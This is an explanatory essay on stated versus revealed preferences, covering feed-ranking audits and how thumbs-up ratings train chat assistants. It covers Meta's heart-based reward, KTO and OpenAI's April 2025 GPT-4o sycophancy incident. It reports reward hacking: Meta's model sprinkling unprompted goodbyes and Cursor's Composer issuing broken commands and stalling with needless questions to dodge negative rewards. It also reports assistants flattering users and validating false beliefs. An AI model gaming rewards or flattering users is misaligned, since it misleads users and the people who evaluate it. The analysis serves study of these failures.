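To build the stated-preference timeline, Milli and colleagues scored each yes as 1, each indifferent answer as 0 and each no as −1. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets for each user and broke ties at random. Unlike the earlier comparisons, this analysis was exploratory and not preregistered. The last column below shows a variant they tried later, with a different rule for ties. All figures are differences from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

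| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Attacks on the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The last row was bound to improve, as in the companies' own tests, because it reports the same answer that was used to choose the items. The falls in anger and hostility are more informative. Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger that engagement ranking had added.

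Hostility fell almost entirely because readers turned down attacks on their own side, which makes the improvement look less impressive. Attacks on the side the reader opposed made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement timeline and 33% in the stated-preference timeline. Partisanship fell because readers turned down tweets from the other side. The stated-preference timeline had the largest share of tweets from the reader's own side among the three original timelines. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the engagement and stated-preference timelines in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

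These readers may have wanted to see their opponents attacked and said so, just as a user may sincerely prefer an assistant that agrees with them. They weren't necessarily confused or careless. Gabriel warned that even well-informed people can want things that harm others.

The variant in the last column subtracts half a point from any tweet that attacks the opposing side. Since scores are normally a whole point apart, the penalty usually only breaks ties between tweets that the reader rated equally. It still halved the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents, to 17%, and readers got just as many of the tweets they had asked for.

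This was possible because a question with three answers produces many ties. The founder might, for example, say yes to twelve of eighteen tweets, be indifferent to three and say no to three, which gives an average of 0.5, close to the average in the audit. The timeline has ten places, so two of the tweets she wants must be left out. If two of the twelve are insults aimed at politicians she dislikes, the system can drop both and still fill the timeline with tweets she wants, whereas a random choice might keep the insults and drop her sister's holiday photos.

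A finer question might show that removing the insults does override her preference. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, she could give the insults a 9 and the photos a 7. The researchers judged that a feed should contain less hostility, and they would need to justify that separately if readers turned out to mind.

### Race, religion and party

Stated preferences have appeared less biased against other groups in research on race and religion. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) begins with a laboratory test of whether haste makes people favour their own group. In the test, 981 people chose four films from recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested a race and a gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage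 points more likely to pick a film if someone from their own group had recommended it, and unrushed participants were 1.4 points more likely. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear preference in either condition, so the evidence from people's choices alone is mixed.

The researchers then audited Facebook. Over video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated friends' posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to [see]"). The News Feed, Facebook's main feed, tended to rank posts higher when users wanted them more. But among posts that a user wanted equally, it ranked those by friends of the user's own race above those by other friends. Posts by own-race friends in the lowest quarter of ratings ranked nearly as high as posts by other friends in the second-lowest quarter. An audit in India found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims.

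Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias in People You May Know, Facebook's friend-suggestion feature. Users reported thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, which fits the idea that quick behaviour introduces bias. But the friend suggestions and the feed differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the laboratory one.

Milli and colleagues read the Facebook audit as evidence that ranking by stated preferences reduces people's exposure to their own group, the opposite of what they found for politics. The ratings support only the narrower claim that a feed based on them would lose the favouritism News Feed added. Such a feed would keep any favouritism in the ratings themselves, which is where the favouritism was on Twitter.

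Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, while some other group biases are more automatic. The difference could also lie in what people are willing to tell a researcher, since many would be embarrassed to say that they prefer posts from their own race, but few would mind saying the same about their own party. Agan and colleagues address this kind of concern by noting that their participants didn't know the study was about discrimination. That lessens the concern, but the participants were still rating their friends' posts while an interviewer watched.

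### Asking people to design a whole feed

People may also ask for more political variety when they judge a feed as a whole. In April 2026, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia reported on 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants first spent one minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts and reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but had not engaged with them any more while scrolling.

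The size of that gap means little because the researchers excluded four people who showed no gap. They wanted to interview people who reacted to low-quality news even though they had given it one coin or none.

In the interviews, each participant chose a fictional user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged a feed for that person from fifteen posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and they resembled the engagement feed less than random orderings did. Their mix of political views was similar to the engagement feed's. One participant placed Fox News and CNN side by side so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content.

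Participants in this study and the Twitter audit answered different questions, which helps explain why the results seem to conflict. The Twitter users judged one tweet at a time for themselves. No single tweet can be balanced, so someone who wanted a balanced feed could ask for it only by saying yes to tweets she disliked. Kim and colleagues let people arrange a whole feed, so participants could choose balance. They were also choosing for somebody else, and it is easier to recommend opposing views to a stranger than to read them oneself. The selection of posts probably mattered too, because the researchers had deliberately included both political sides among the fifteen.

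Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but even after an hour of reflection they couldn't tell which news sources were reliable, so they ended up with attention-grabbing posts.

### From eighteen tweets to a working feed

The Twitter participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and more of them were Democrats. 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Judging about twenty tweets took half an hour, so some answers may reflect fatigue, even though the researchers removed people who failed attention checks.

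The audit also captured each timeline at a single moment. If a platform ranked by stated preference for a year, writers would learn which posts ranked well, and users would follow different accounts. The old ranking influenced even the chronological timeline, because people often follow accounts that the engagement timeline has shown them. It is also unclear whether a changed feed would change its readers. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months.

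The small pool of tweets matters most for the political result. Keeping ten of eighteen tweets leaves little room for choice, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the pool. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. But a platform choosing from thousands of tweets could also fill every slot in the feed with the reader's own side.

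A working feed would also have to predict most of the answers, and predictions could exaggerate the political lean. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm gives similar posts similar scores and loses what made each one different, so a small difference between groups accounts for more of the remaining variation. When they trained a recommender on the rushed choices of the white men, who had shown no clear bias, it still ranked films recommended by their own group 3.3 places higher than the others.

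The same effect could be large for survey predictions. Suppose a reader's real answers correlate at only 0.1 with whether a tweet comes from her own side, and the platform's predictions correlate with her real answers at 0.2, which one platform gave as its typical figure at the 2024 workshop. If the predictions are right on average and the model can tell which side a tweet comes from, the predictions can correlate with the tweet's side at 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. A feed ranked by those predictions would then sort tweets by party five times as strongly as the reader's own answers would.

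## How a thumbs-up becomes a training signal for an assistant

When the founder of the meal-kit business presses thumbs-up under an assistant's praise, her rating goes into a dataset and doesn't immediately change the assistant. The assistant's developer may later use the dataset to train a model that predicts ratings, to train the assistant itself, or to decide whether to release a new version. Companies publish little about these steps. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts, describing how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on the heart emojis that users had given it.

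### From the button to a labelled example

Most answers never get a rating. In Meta AI, a user gives a heart by pressing and holding a message and picking the emoji, and only about 0.1% of messages receive one. These users are self-selected, and their hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly.

The company then has to attach the rating to some text. Anthropic states that when someone presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID, and may train models on it. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists the thumbs button and the user's general permission as separate grounds for using a chat, so pressing the button can contribute a conversation even if the user hasn't given that permission. Anthropic doesn't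 say there how much its training relies on these ratings.

At Meta, each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it didn't. The label applies to the last answer, though the user may have been reacting to something earlier. The zeros are harder to interpret because they cover both terrible answers and good ones that people used without reacting to them. A thumbs-down button at least separates users who report being unhappy from those who give no feedback.

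Users also sometimes praise an assistant for the wrong thing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines the praise and complaints that users typed in two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS, where people mostly came to test chatbots, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than the rest. Many were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users praised the model for complying. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality.

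Han and colleagues had a related problem. Their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. They tried using a safety classifier to filter out the examples that caused this, but it barely helped, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

### Learning the chance of a thumbs-up

A reward model for thumbs ratings turns its score *r* for an answer into a probability *p* that the user will approve, using the same S-shaped curve as the survey models in feeds. Training minimises a quantity called *binary cross-entropy*:

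$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here *y* is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down (or, at Meta, for the absence of a heart). If the model predicts a 0.9 chance that the founder will approve, the loss is 0.11 if she presses thumbs-up and 2.30 if she presses thumbs-down.

Each example pushes *r* up or down in proportion to *y* − *p*. If users approve of seven in ten answers of a certain kind, the pushes cancel out when *p* reaches 0.7, so the model settles there. The loss has no term for whether the answer was correct, so accuracy affects the score only as far as it affects which button users press.

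Han and colleagues trained their model on a million examples. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%. On later conversations, the model scored an answer with a heart higher than one without in about 85% of random pairings. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

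Comparisons have an advantage over single ratings because when a rater chooses between two answers to the same prompt, the prompt can't explain the choice. With single ratings, the model may learn that cheerful users give more hearts, which doesn't teach it how to answer them. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking a public set of comparisons and keeping only one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the amount of data grew. However, the labels came from raters, so the experiment measured the effect of losing the pairs but not the effect of whatever else influences whether a user clicks a button.

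### Training directly on good and bad examples

A developer can also skip the reward model and use Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) to train the assistant directly on answers labelled good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

KTO keeps a frozen copy of the assistant from before training. For each labelled answer it measures how much more likely the current assistant is to write that answer than the frozen copy:

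$$r = \ln\frac{\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

The symbol π stands for the probability that the current assistant writes the answer, and π with the subscript "ref" for the frozen copy's probability. The method then subtracts a reference point, $z_0$, which estimates how far the assistant has drifted from the copy overall. The value of an example is

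$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve that turned a score into a probability above, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Training maximises the average of *v*. A thumbs-up therefore makes an answer more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely. Subtracting $z_0$ means that the assistant gains little by changing indiscriminately, so it has to find what distinguishes the good answers.

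The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the weighted total of good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times the weighted total of bad ones. If users gave 900 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs, each thumbs-down would count six to nine times as much as each thumbs-up.

In experiments on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of answers. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO with 90% of the good examples removed. But the data came from research datasets, mostly comparisons split into good and bad answers, and not from people pressing a thumbs button while trying to get something done.

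KTO also tends to give little weight to examples that contradict what the assistant has already learned. An example's effect on training is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when β(r − z₀) is 0 and about 0.018 when it is 4 or −4. A thumbs-up on an answer that the assistant has become very unlikely to write thus has about 7% of the maximum effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this may be an advantage, since such a label may be a mistake, but they acknowledge that the method may also give little weight to examples that are correct but hard to learn. For example, if most users reward flattery and the assistant has moved a long way towards it, KTO would mostly treat a rare thumbs-up for candour as noise.

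Liu and colleagues tried KTO on feedback from real conversations, with uneven results. After training on WildChat, Mistral-7B, which started out weak, improved from 3.09 to 5.08 out of 10 on a test of short questions. Vicuna-7B went from 6.09 to only 6.15 on the same test and got slightly worse on harder questions. These results were partly due to errors in identifying feedback, not only to the feedback itself. The researchers used a language model to find the praise and complaints. When they checked it against full conversations they had labelled themselves, it correctly classified only 55% of messages as praise, complaint or neither. A thumbs button would avoid that source of error.

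Developers still use KTO when labels come from a source other than thumbs-up ratings. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models on the results of running code.

### Adding thumbs to the other rewards

Companies rarely train an assistant on predicted thumbs alone. They usually combine several rewards, and the balance between them can decide which answer wins. Imagine that an assistant can give the founder a frank answer about customer retention or a flattering one. The main reward model scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs model gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs have a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are

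$$\text{frank} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w$$

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins once thumbs have more than 40% of the weight.

The flattering answer can also win without any increase in the weight on thumbs. Say the main reward has 70% of the weight and thumbs have 30%, so the frank answer leads 0.71 to 0.66. The company then adds a third reward, perhaps for using up-to-date information, and gives it 30% of the weight, all taken from the main reward, which falls to 40%. If both answers score equally on the new reward, the winner depends on the other two. They now contribute 0.47 to the frank answer and 0.48 to the flattering one, so the flattering answer wins.

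Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model: one with no Love reward, one with a Love weight of 0.1, and one with 0.3. Unlike in the founder's example, they applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much each task counted in training. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. They then tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

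| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, because it means about 1,280 messages in a million received a heart instead of 1,000. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while the same person may send many prompts and give many hearts.

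The fall in helpfulness is also hard to interpret. The score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, and such scores have no natural zero, so a 16% drop doesn't mean the answers were 16% less useful. The drop does show that pleasing the users who give hearts moved the model away from what annotators preferred.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because satisfied users were leaving. The assistant learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was satisfied or leaving. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the heaviest Love weight replied with one farewell after another. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The unprompted goodbyes are a mild fault compared with the manipulation that researchers have produced in simulations of training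 on user feedback, but the basic cause is the same. The assistant found a way to raise the predicted rating without giving a better answer.

### Choosing which version to launch

A company can also use thumbs ratings without training on them, in A/B tests like those used for new feed rankings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests before a launch, with measures that include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

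In training, the founder's thumbs-up is attached to a particular answer and makes similar answers more likely. In an A/B test, it only adds one to a version's total. The test can't train the assistant to flatter, but it can lead the company to launch the version that flatters more. Over a series of updates, these choices would select for approval even if no one trained on a rating.

Using thumbs-up ratings both to train and to test an assistant weakens the test, just as higher survey ratings were weak evidence that feeds trained on survey answers had improved. If an assistant has learned to collect undeserved thumbs-ups, the test will count that fault as an improvement. The 28% rise in hearts at Meta has this limitation.

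A reward model offers an even quicker check. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of prompts, and the average predicted rate of heart reactions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate. They suggest using the score to block versions that would please users less, alongside checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the prediction may be less reliable for a model that has learned to exploit the reward model. The team's results with "bye" give some reason to expect this.

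### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of thumbs data contributing to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI later admitted that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and told its inventor to invest $30,000.

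OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, on 2 May, it explained how it had built the update. Its teams usually test many small changes separately and then combine them. This time they included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

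One of the changes was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

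OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't say how much weight each signal had or what the primary signal consisted of. The primary signal may have included raters' careful judgements, scores for following the company's published rules of behaviour (the Model Spec), or something else, so outsiders can't conclude that quick labels outweighed reflective ones. It's also unclear how new the thumbs data was. OpenAI's first post described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the change in April may have been to add a separate reward based on ratings it already used.

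OpenAI's launch checks failed and made the training problem worse. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

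By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A later New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, and that OpenAI overruled them when A/B testing showed users kept coming back (quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when executives received puzzling emails from people who were having what they considered incredible conversations with ChatGPT.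 Those emails came before the April update, so the update's reward based on thumbs ratings explains at most part of the wider problem.

OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting and using feedback. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't say how or whether it had removed the thumbs reward.

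Long-term satisfaction may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the company measures it by whether people return. According to the Times, returning users were an argument for launching the sycophantic model. A months-long test might have given a different result, but people who enjoy being agreed with could also keep coming back for months. The promise to let testers block a launch addresses the failure more directly, because the testers' judgement doesn't depend on users' approval.

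### The case for user ratings

Supporters of user feedback think that dropping thumbs ratings from training because of what happened in April 2025 would throw away the best information about what people need. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and judge on behalf of users whose goals and circumstances they don't share. The founder knows her town, her savings and when she has to sign the lease, which a rater reading her question does not, and she will have to live with the consequences of a bad answer.

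Users also provide far more labels than paid raters can, and those labels cover whatever people are asking about that week. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO assuming that good-or-bad ratings are weaker than comparisons but cheaper, faster and more plentiful. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI defended the thumbs signal as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

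Ratings are also somewhat related to whether people return to the product. At Meta, users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-downs went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and someone who already likes chatbots will probably give more hearts and return more often, whatever the answers are like.

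The strongest argument is that users notice faults that other judges miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in answers to difficult questions. One type of error removed an essential detail. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete every account. It still looks plausible on the page, but anyone who runs it will find out. The researchers asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's complaint, and did the same with complaints from real conversations. A third model judged how often each revision fixed the problem:

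| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model to judge which revision was better overall. For real complaints about the larger model's answers, the judge chose the corrected revision only 34% of the time. This suggests that automated judges can make user feedback look useless even when it helps fix the problem.

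The planted errors are stronger evidence for this than the real complaints. When people checked whether the judge was right that a problem had been fixed, agreement beyond chance was 0.81 for planted errors (1 would be perfect) but only 0.24 for real complaints. The researchers also excluded about half of the real feedback, such as a request for a vegan recipe from someone who hadn't mentioned being vegan, because it applied to only one user.

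Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply to Liu and colleagues, who had found less benefit from user feedback. Liu's team had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from the original prompt alone or with the old answer and the complaint. In only 19% of comparisons, a reward model preferred the rewrite that used the complaint. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. The rise is consistent with judges missing what they haven't been told about, but the feedback still brought no overall advantage. The stronger model may have written better answers from scratch than when it was shown a weak one.

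Both studies concern written complaints, which developers can use to find what to fix. A developer who saw only a thumbs-down on the database command would know that something was wrong but not that the command deleted every account. The result is good evidence for listening to users but weaker evidence for training on their thumbs ratings. It also supports using complaints more than praise, because a user who has run into an error has learned something since she first read the answer, whereas the founder gave her thumbs-up before she had tested anything.

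Coding assistants can collect reactions from users who have done some testing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, puts a version of its Composer model into the product, turns users' responses into rewards, and trains the next version on them. According to Daily Dose of DS, which dates the announcement to March 2026, the rewards depend partly on whether a programmer keeps a suggested edit or sends a dissatisfied follow-up message, and a new version can ship every five hours. A kept edit is still a revealed preference, but the programmer may well have run the code before deciding.

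The measured gains were modest. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that edits lasted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to get around the rewards by issuing broken commands when a proper attempt might have earned a negative reward, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits, since a programmer can't reject an edit the model hasn't made.

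## How considered judgements are collected for assistant training

A programmer can run a suggested edit before deciding whether to keep it, but most users have no quick way to test an answer. A developer who wants considered judgements of those answers has to arrange for them, and there are four main ways to do it:

| Method | What the judge works from | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Two answers, written guidelines and perhaps sources | A preferred answer, sometimes with reasons |
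| Users asked again later | An old answer and whatever has happened since | A second rating of that answer |
| People who deliberate first | An interview or dialogue about what matters to them | Values to judge answers by, or better-informed labels |
| A language model | Records of what people have said or chosen | A predicted label for any answer |

### Paid raters with written guidelines

Raters usually compare answers using guidelines on what makes one better than another. If a founder asks about a plan for a meal-kit business, the guidelines might tell raters to prefer the answer that identifies the biggest risk to the founder's money, even if the other is more encouraging.

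The company also chooses which prompts raters see and can discard careless work. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models trained for a live product, cites this control as a reason to rely on data from raters. The team used a model trained on preference data as the main reward and predictions of user behaviour as secondary ones, because signals from live users stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

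Good guidelines don't help if the rater fails to notice what is wrong with an answer. Suppose that raters who spot the problem with customer retention choose the frank answer 95% of the time, and raters who miss it do so only 30% of the time. If a share *d* of raters spot the problem, then

$$\text{share choosing the frank answer} = 0.95d + 0.30(1-d) = 0.30 + 0.65d$$

When one rater in ten spots the problem, the frank answer wins only 36.5% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score flattery higher even though the guidelines forbid it. The frank answer wins a majority only when more than about 31% of raters spot the problem. When 60% do, it wins 69% of comparisons.

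Extra time raises *d* if the flaw is visible in the plan itself, for example in a spreadsheet that assumes no customer ever cancels. If the rater can see the flaw only by comparing the plan with rival firms' figures, the rater needs a source for those figures.

A rater who has to name the weakest claim in an answer must at least look for one, though writing reasons doesn't give her new facts. Written reasons also let the company check her work. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that it is hard to tell which values lie behind a bare choice between two answers. If the rater also writes "B is more supportive", a reviewer can see that she ignored the guideline about risk.

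A language model could also write a critique of each answer for the rater to read first. This might raise *d* with little effort, since a model can point out the retention assumption in seconds. But raters who rely on critiques will tend to miss what the model misses. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a strong model often failed to prefer revisions that had fixed a real user's complaint. A confident but mistaken critique could also lead a rater not to choose a good answer.

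All of these aids take time to use. If the company pays by the comparison or sets a high daily target, raters have an incentive to skip the sources and write the shortest acceptable reason. *d* then falls back towards 10%, and the company gets quick verdicts even though its raters have a forty-page rulebook.

Experts can save time by writing the criteria and letting other people, or a model, apply them. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with over 90 physicians from more than 30 countries to write rubrics, or scoring guides, for evaluating complex, multi-turn conversations. An hour that a doctor spends thinking about one criterion can then inform thousands of judgements. But a rubric covers only the faults its writers foresaw, so it has no criterion for a problem like the one in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI's testers sensed but couldn't name.

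### Asking users again later

Raters can check facts, but to find out how the advice worked out for the founder, the developer has to go back to her. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that follows up with users when something relevant seems to have happened.

BITE detects conversations with an assistant on nine topics, including shopping, travel, job applications and relationships. When one ends, a pop-up asks the user to rate how useful, clear, harmless, relevant, accurate and trustworthy it was, each on a five-point scale. The extension then monitors her browsing and email for a related event. If she asked about holiday destinations and later receives a booking confirmation, a second pop-up asks whether the conversation influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently. It also asks whether she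 will share her browsing history from between the conversation and the booking. Otherwise, that history stays on her computer.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants gave follow-up judgements on 71 of them (39%). The initial and follow-up ratings differed most on trust and relevance, and most of the trust ratings that changed went down. Participants said they changed their minds because they checked other sources or reconsidered their options, not just because time had passed.

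The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence when people rate six qualities. If nothing had changed, six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about 24% of the time. The question's wording may also have influenced the ratings, because asking people whether they would rate something differently encourages them to find a difference. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory and don't claim that the later rating is the correct one. BITE doesn't train or adjust any assistant.

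Waiting for an event before asking a second question affects which users are asked. The traveller who books a trip gets the question, but someone who stays at home because of a discouraging answer may never get it. In the founder's case, BITE might detect an email about a kitchen lease. If the assistant had talked her out of the business, there would be no lease and perhaps no follow-up, so the developer would hear less about cases where frank advice worked. Asking a random sample of users after a fixed delay would avoid this problem, but many would have nothing to report yet.

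Some people also never come to regret bad advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the assistant had validated, and seemed to have acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In another group of about 50, users had sent personal messages drafted or coached by the assistant, and many regretted it almost immediately. A follow-up survey would probably get low ratings from the second group and high ones from many in the first. But the researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell who changed their mind later.

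### A survey question for an assistant

Facebook's question, "Is this post worth your time?", doesn't carry over easily to an assistant. The founder could honestly have answered yes straight after reading the praise, since it took her half a minute and cheered her up. A delayed question might look like this:

> On 4 March you asked for an opinion on your meal-kit plan. Your question and the assistant's answer are below. **Knowing what you know now, should the assistant have answered differently?**
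>
> No · Yes, on something minor · Yes, on something important · Too early to tell · I don't remember enough to judge

Anyone who chose one of the two "yes" options would get a box in which to explain what the answer should have said. Showing the original text ties the rating to a particular answer and reduces the strain on memory. The last two options let people avoid guessing. The question is still much harder than Facebook's:

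| | "Is this post worth your time?" | The delayed question |
|---|---|---|
| What she judges | A post she has just seen | One answer from an old conversation |
| What she compares it with | Other uses of a minute | An answer she never saw |
| What she needs to know | How the post struck her | What she did next and how it turned out |
| When to ask | Straight away | After the consequences, which may take days or years |

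The developer first has to decide which answer to show. The assistant might have praised the plan in its first reply, then raised the retention problem in its eighth, after the founder mentioned a rival. If the survey shows only the first reply, she may mark down a conversation that ended well. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that satisfaction depends on the whole course of a dialogue, including whether the assistant recovers from early errors. Satisfaction fell most sharply when a user worked consistently at a task while the replies became less and less relevant. Averaging the ratings of separate replies would miss that pattern.

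Asking about the whole conversation creates the opposite problem. If the founder says no to a conversation of ten replies because one was bad, and the developer attaches that label to each reply, the nine good ones will be labelled bad too. The developer could show her a summary and let her pick the reply that mattered, but a model would probably have to write the summary, and it might leave out the sentence that misled her.

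The founder also has to imagine how the assistant could have answered differently. In *Constructive Alignment*, a person no longer endorses a course of events if she would judge some readily available revision of it to be better. The paper leaves open how to elicit that judgement and which parts of the events count as open to revision. The founder might wish the assistant had warned her that a competitor would open across the street in April, but no revision available in March could have included that warning. The comment box helps because it lets a reader distinguish warnings the assistant could have given from those that required knowing the future.

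A company also has to keep a conversation long enough to ask the user about it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues explain that Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period and user-rated ones for longer, so they had to use rated conversations to study a whole year. A company with similar rules that asked people about advice from a year ago might be able to reach only those who had pressed a thumbs button at the time.

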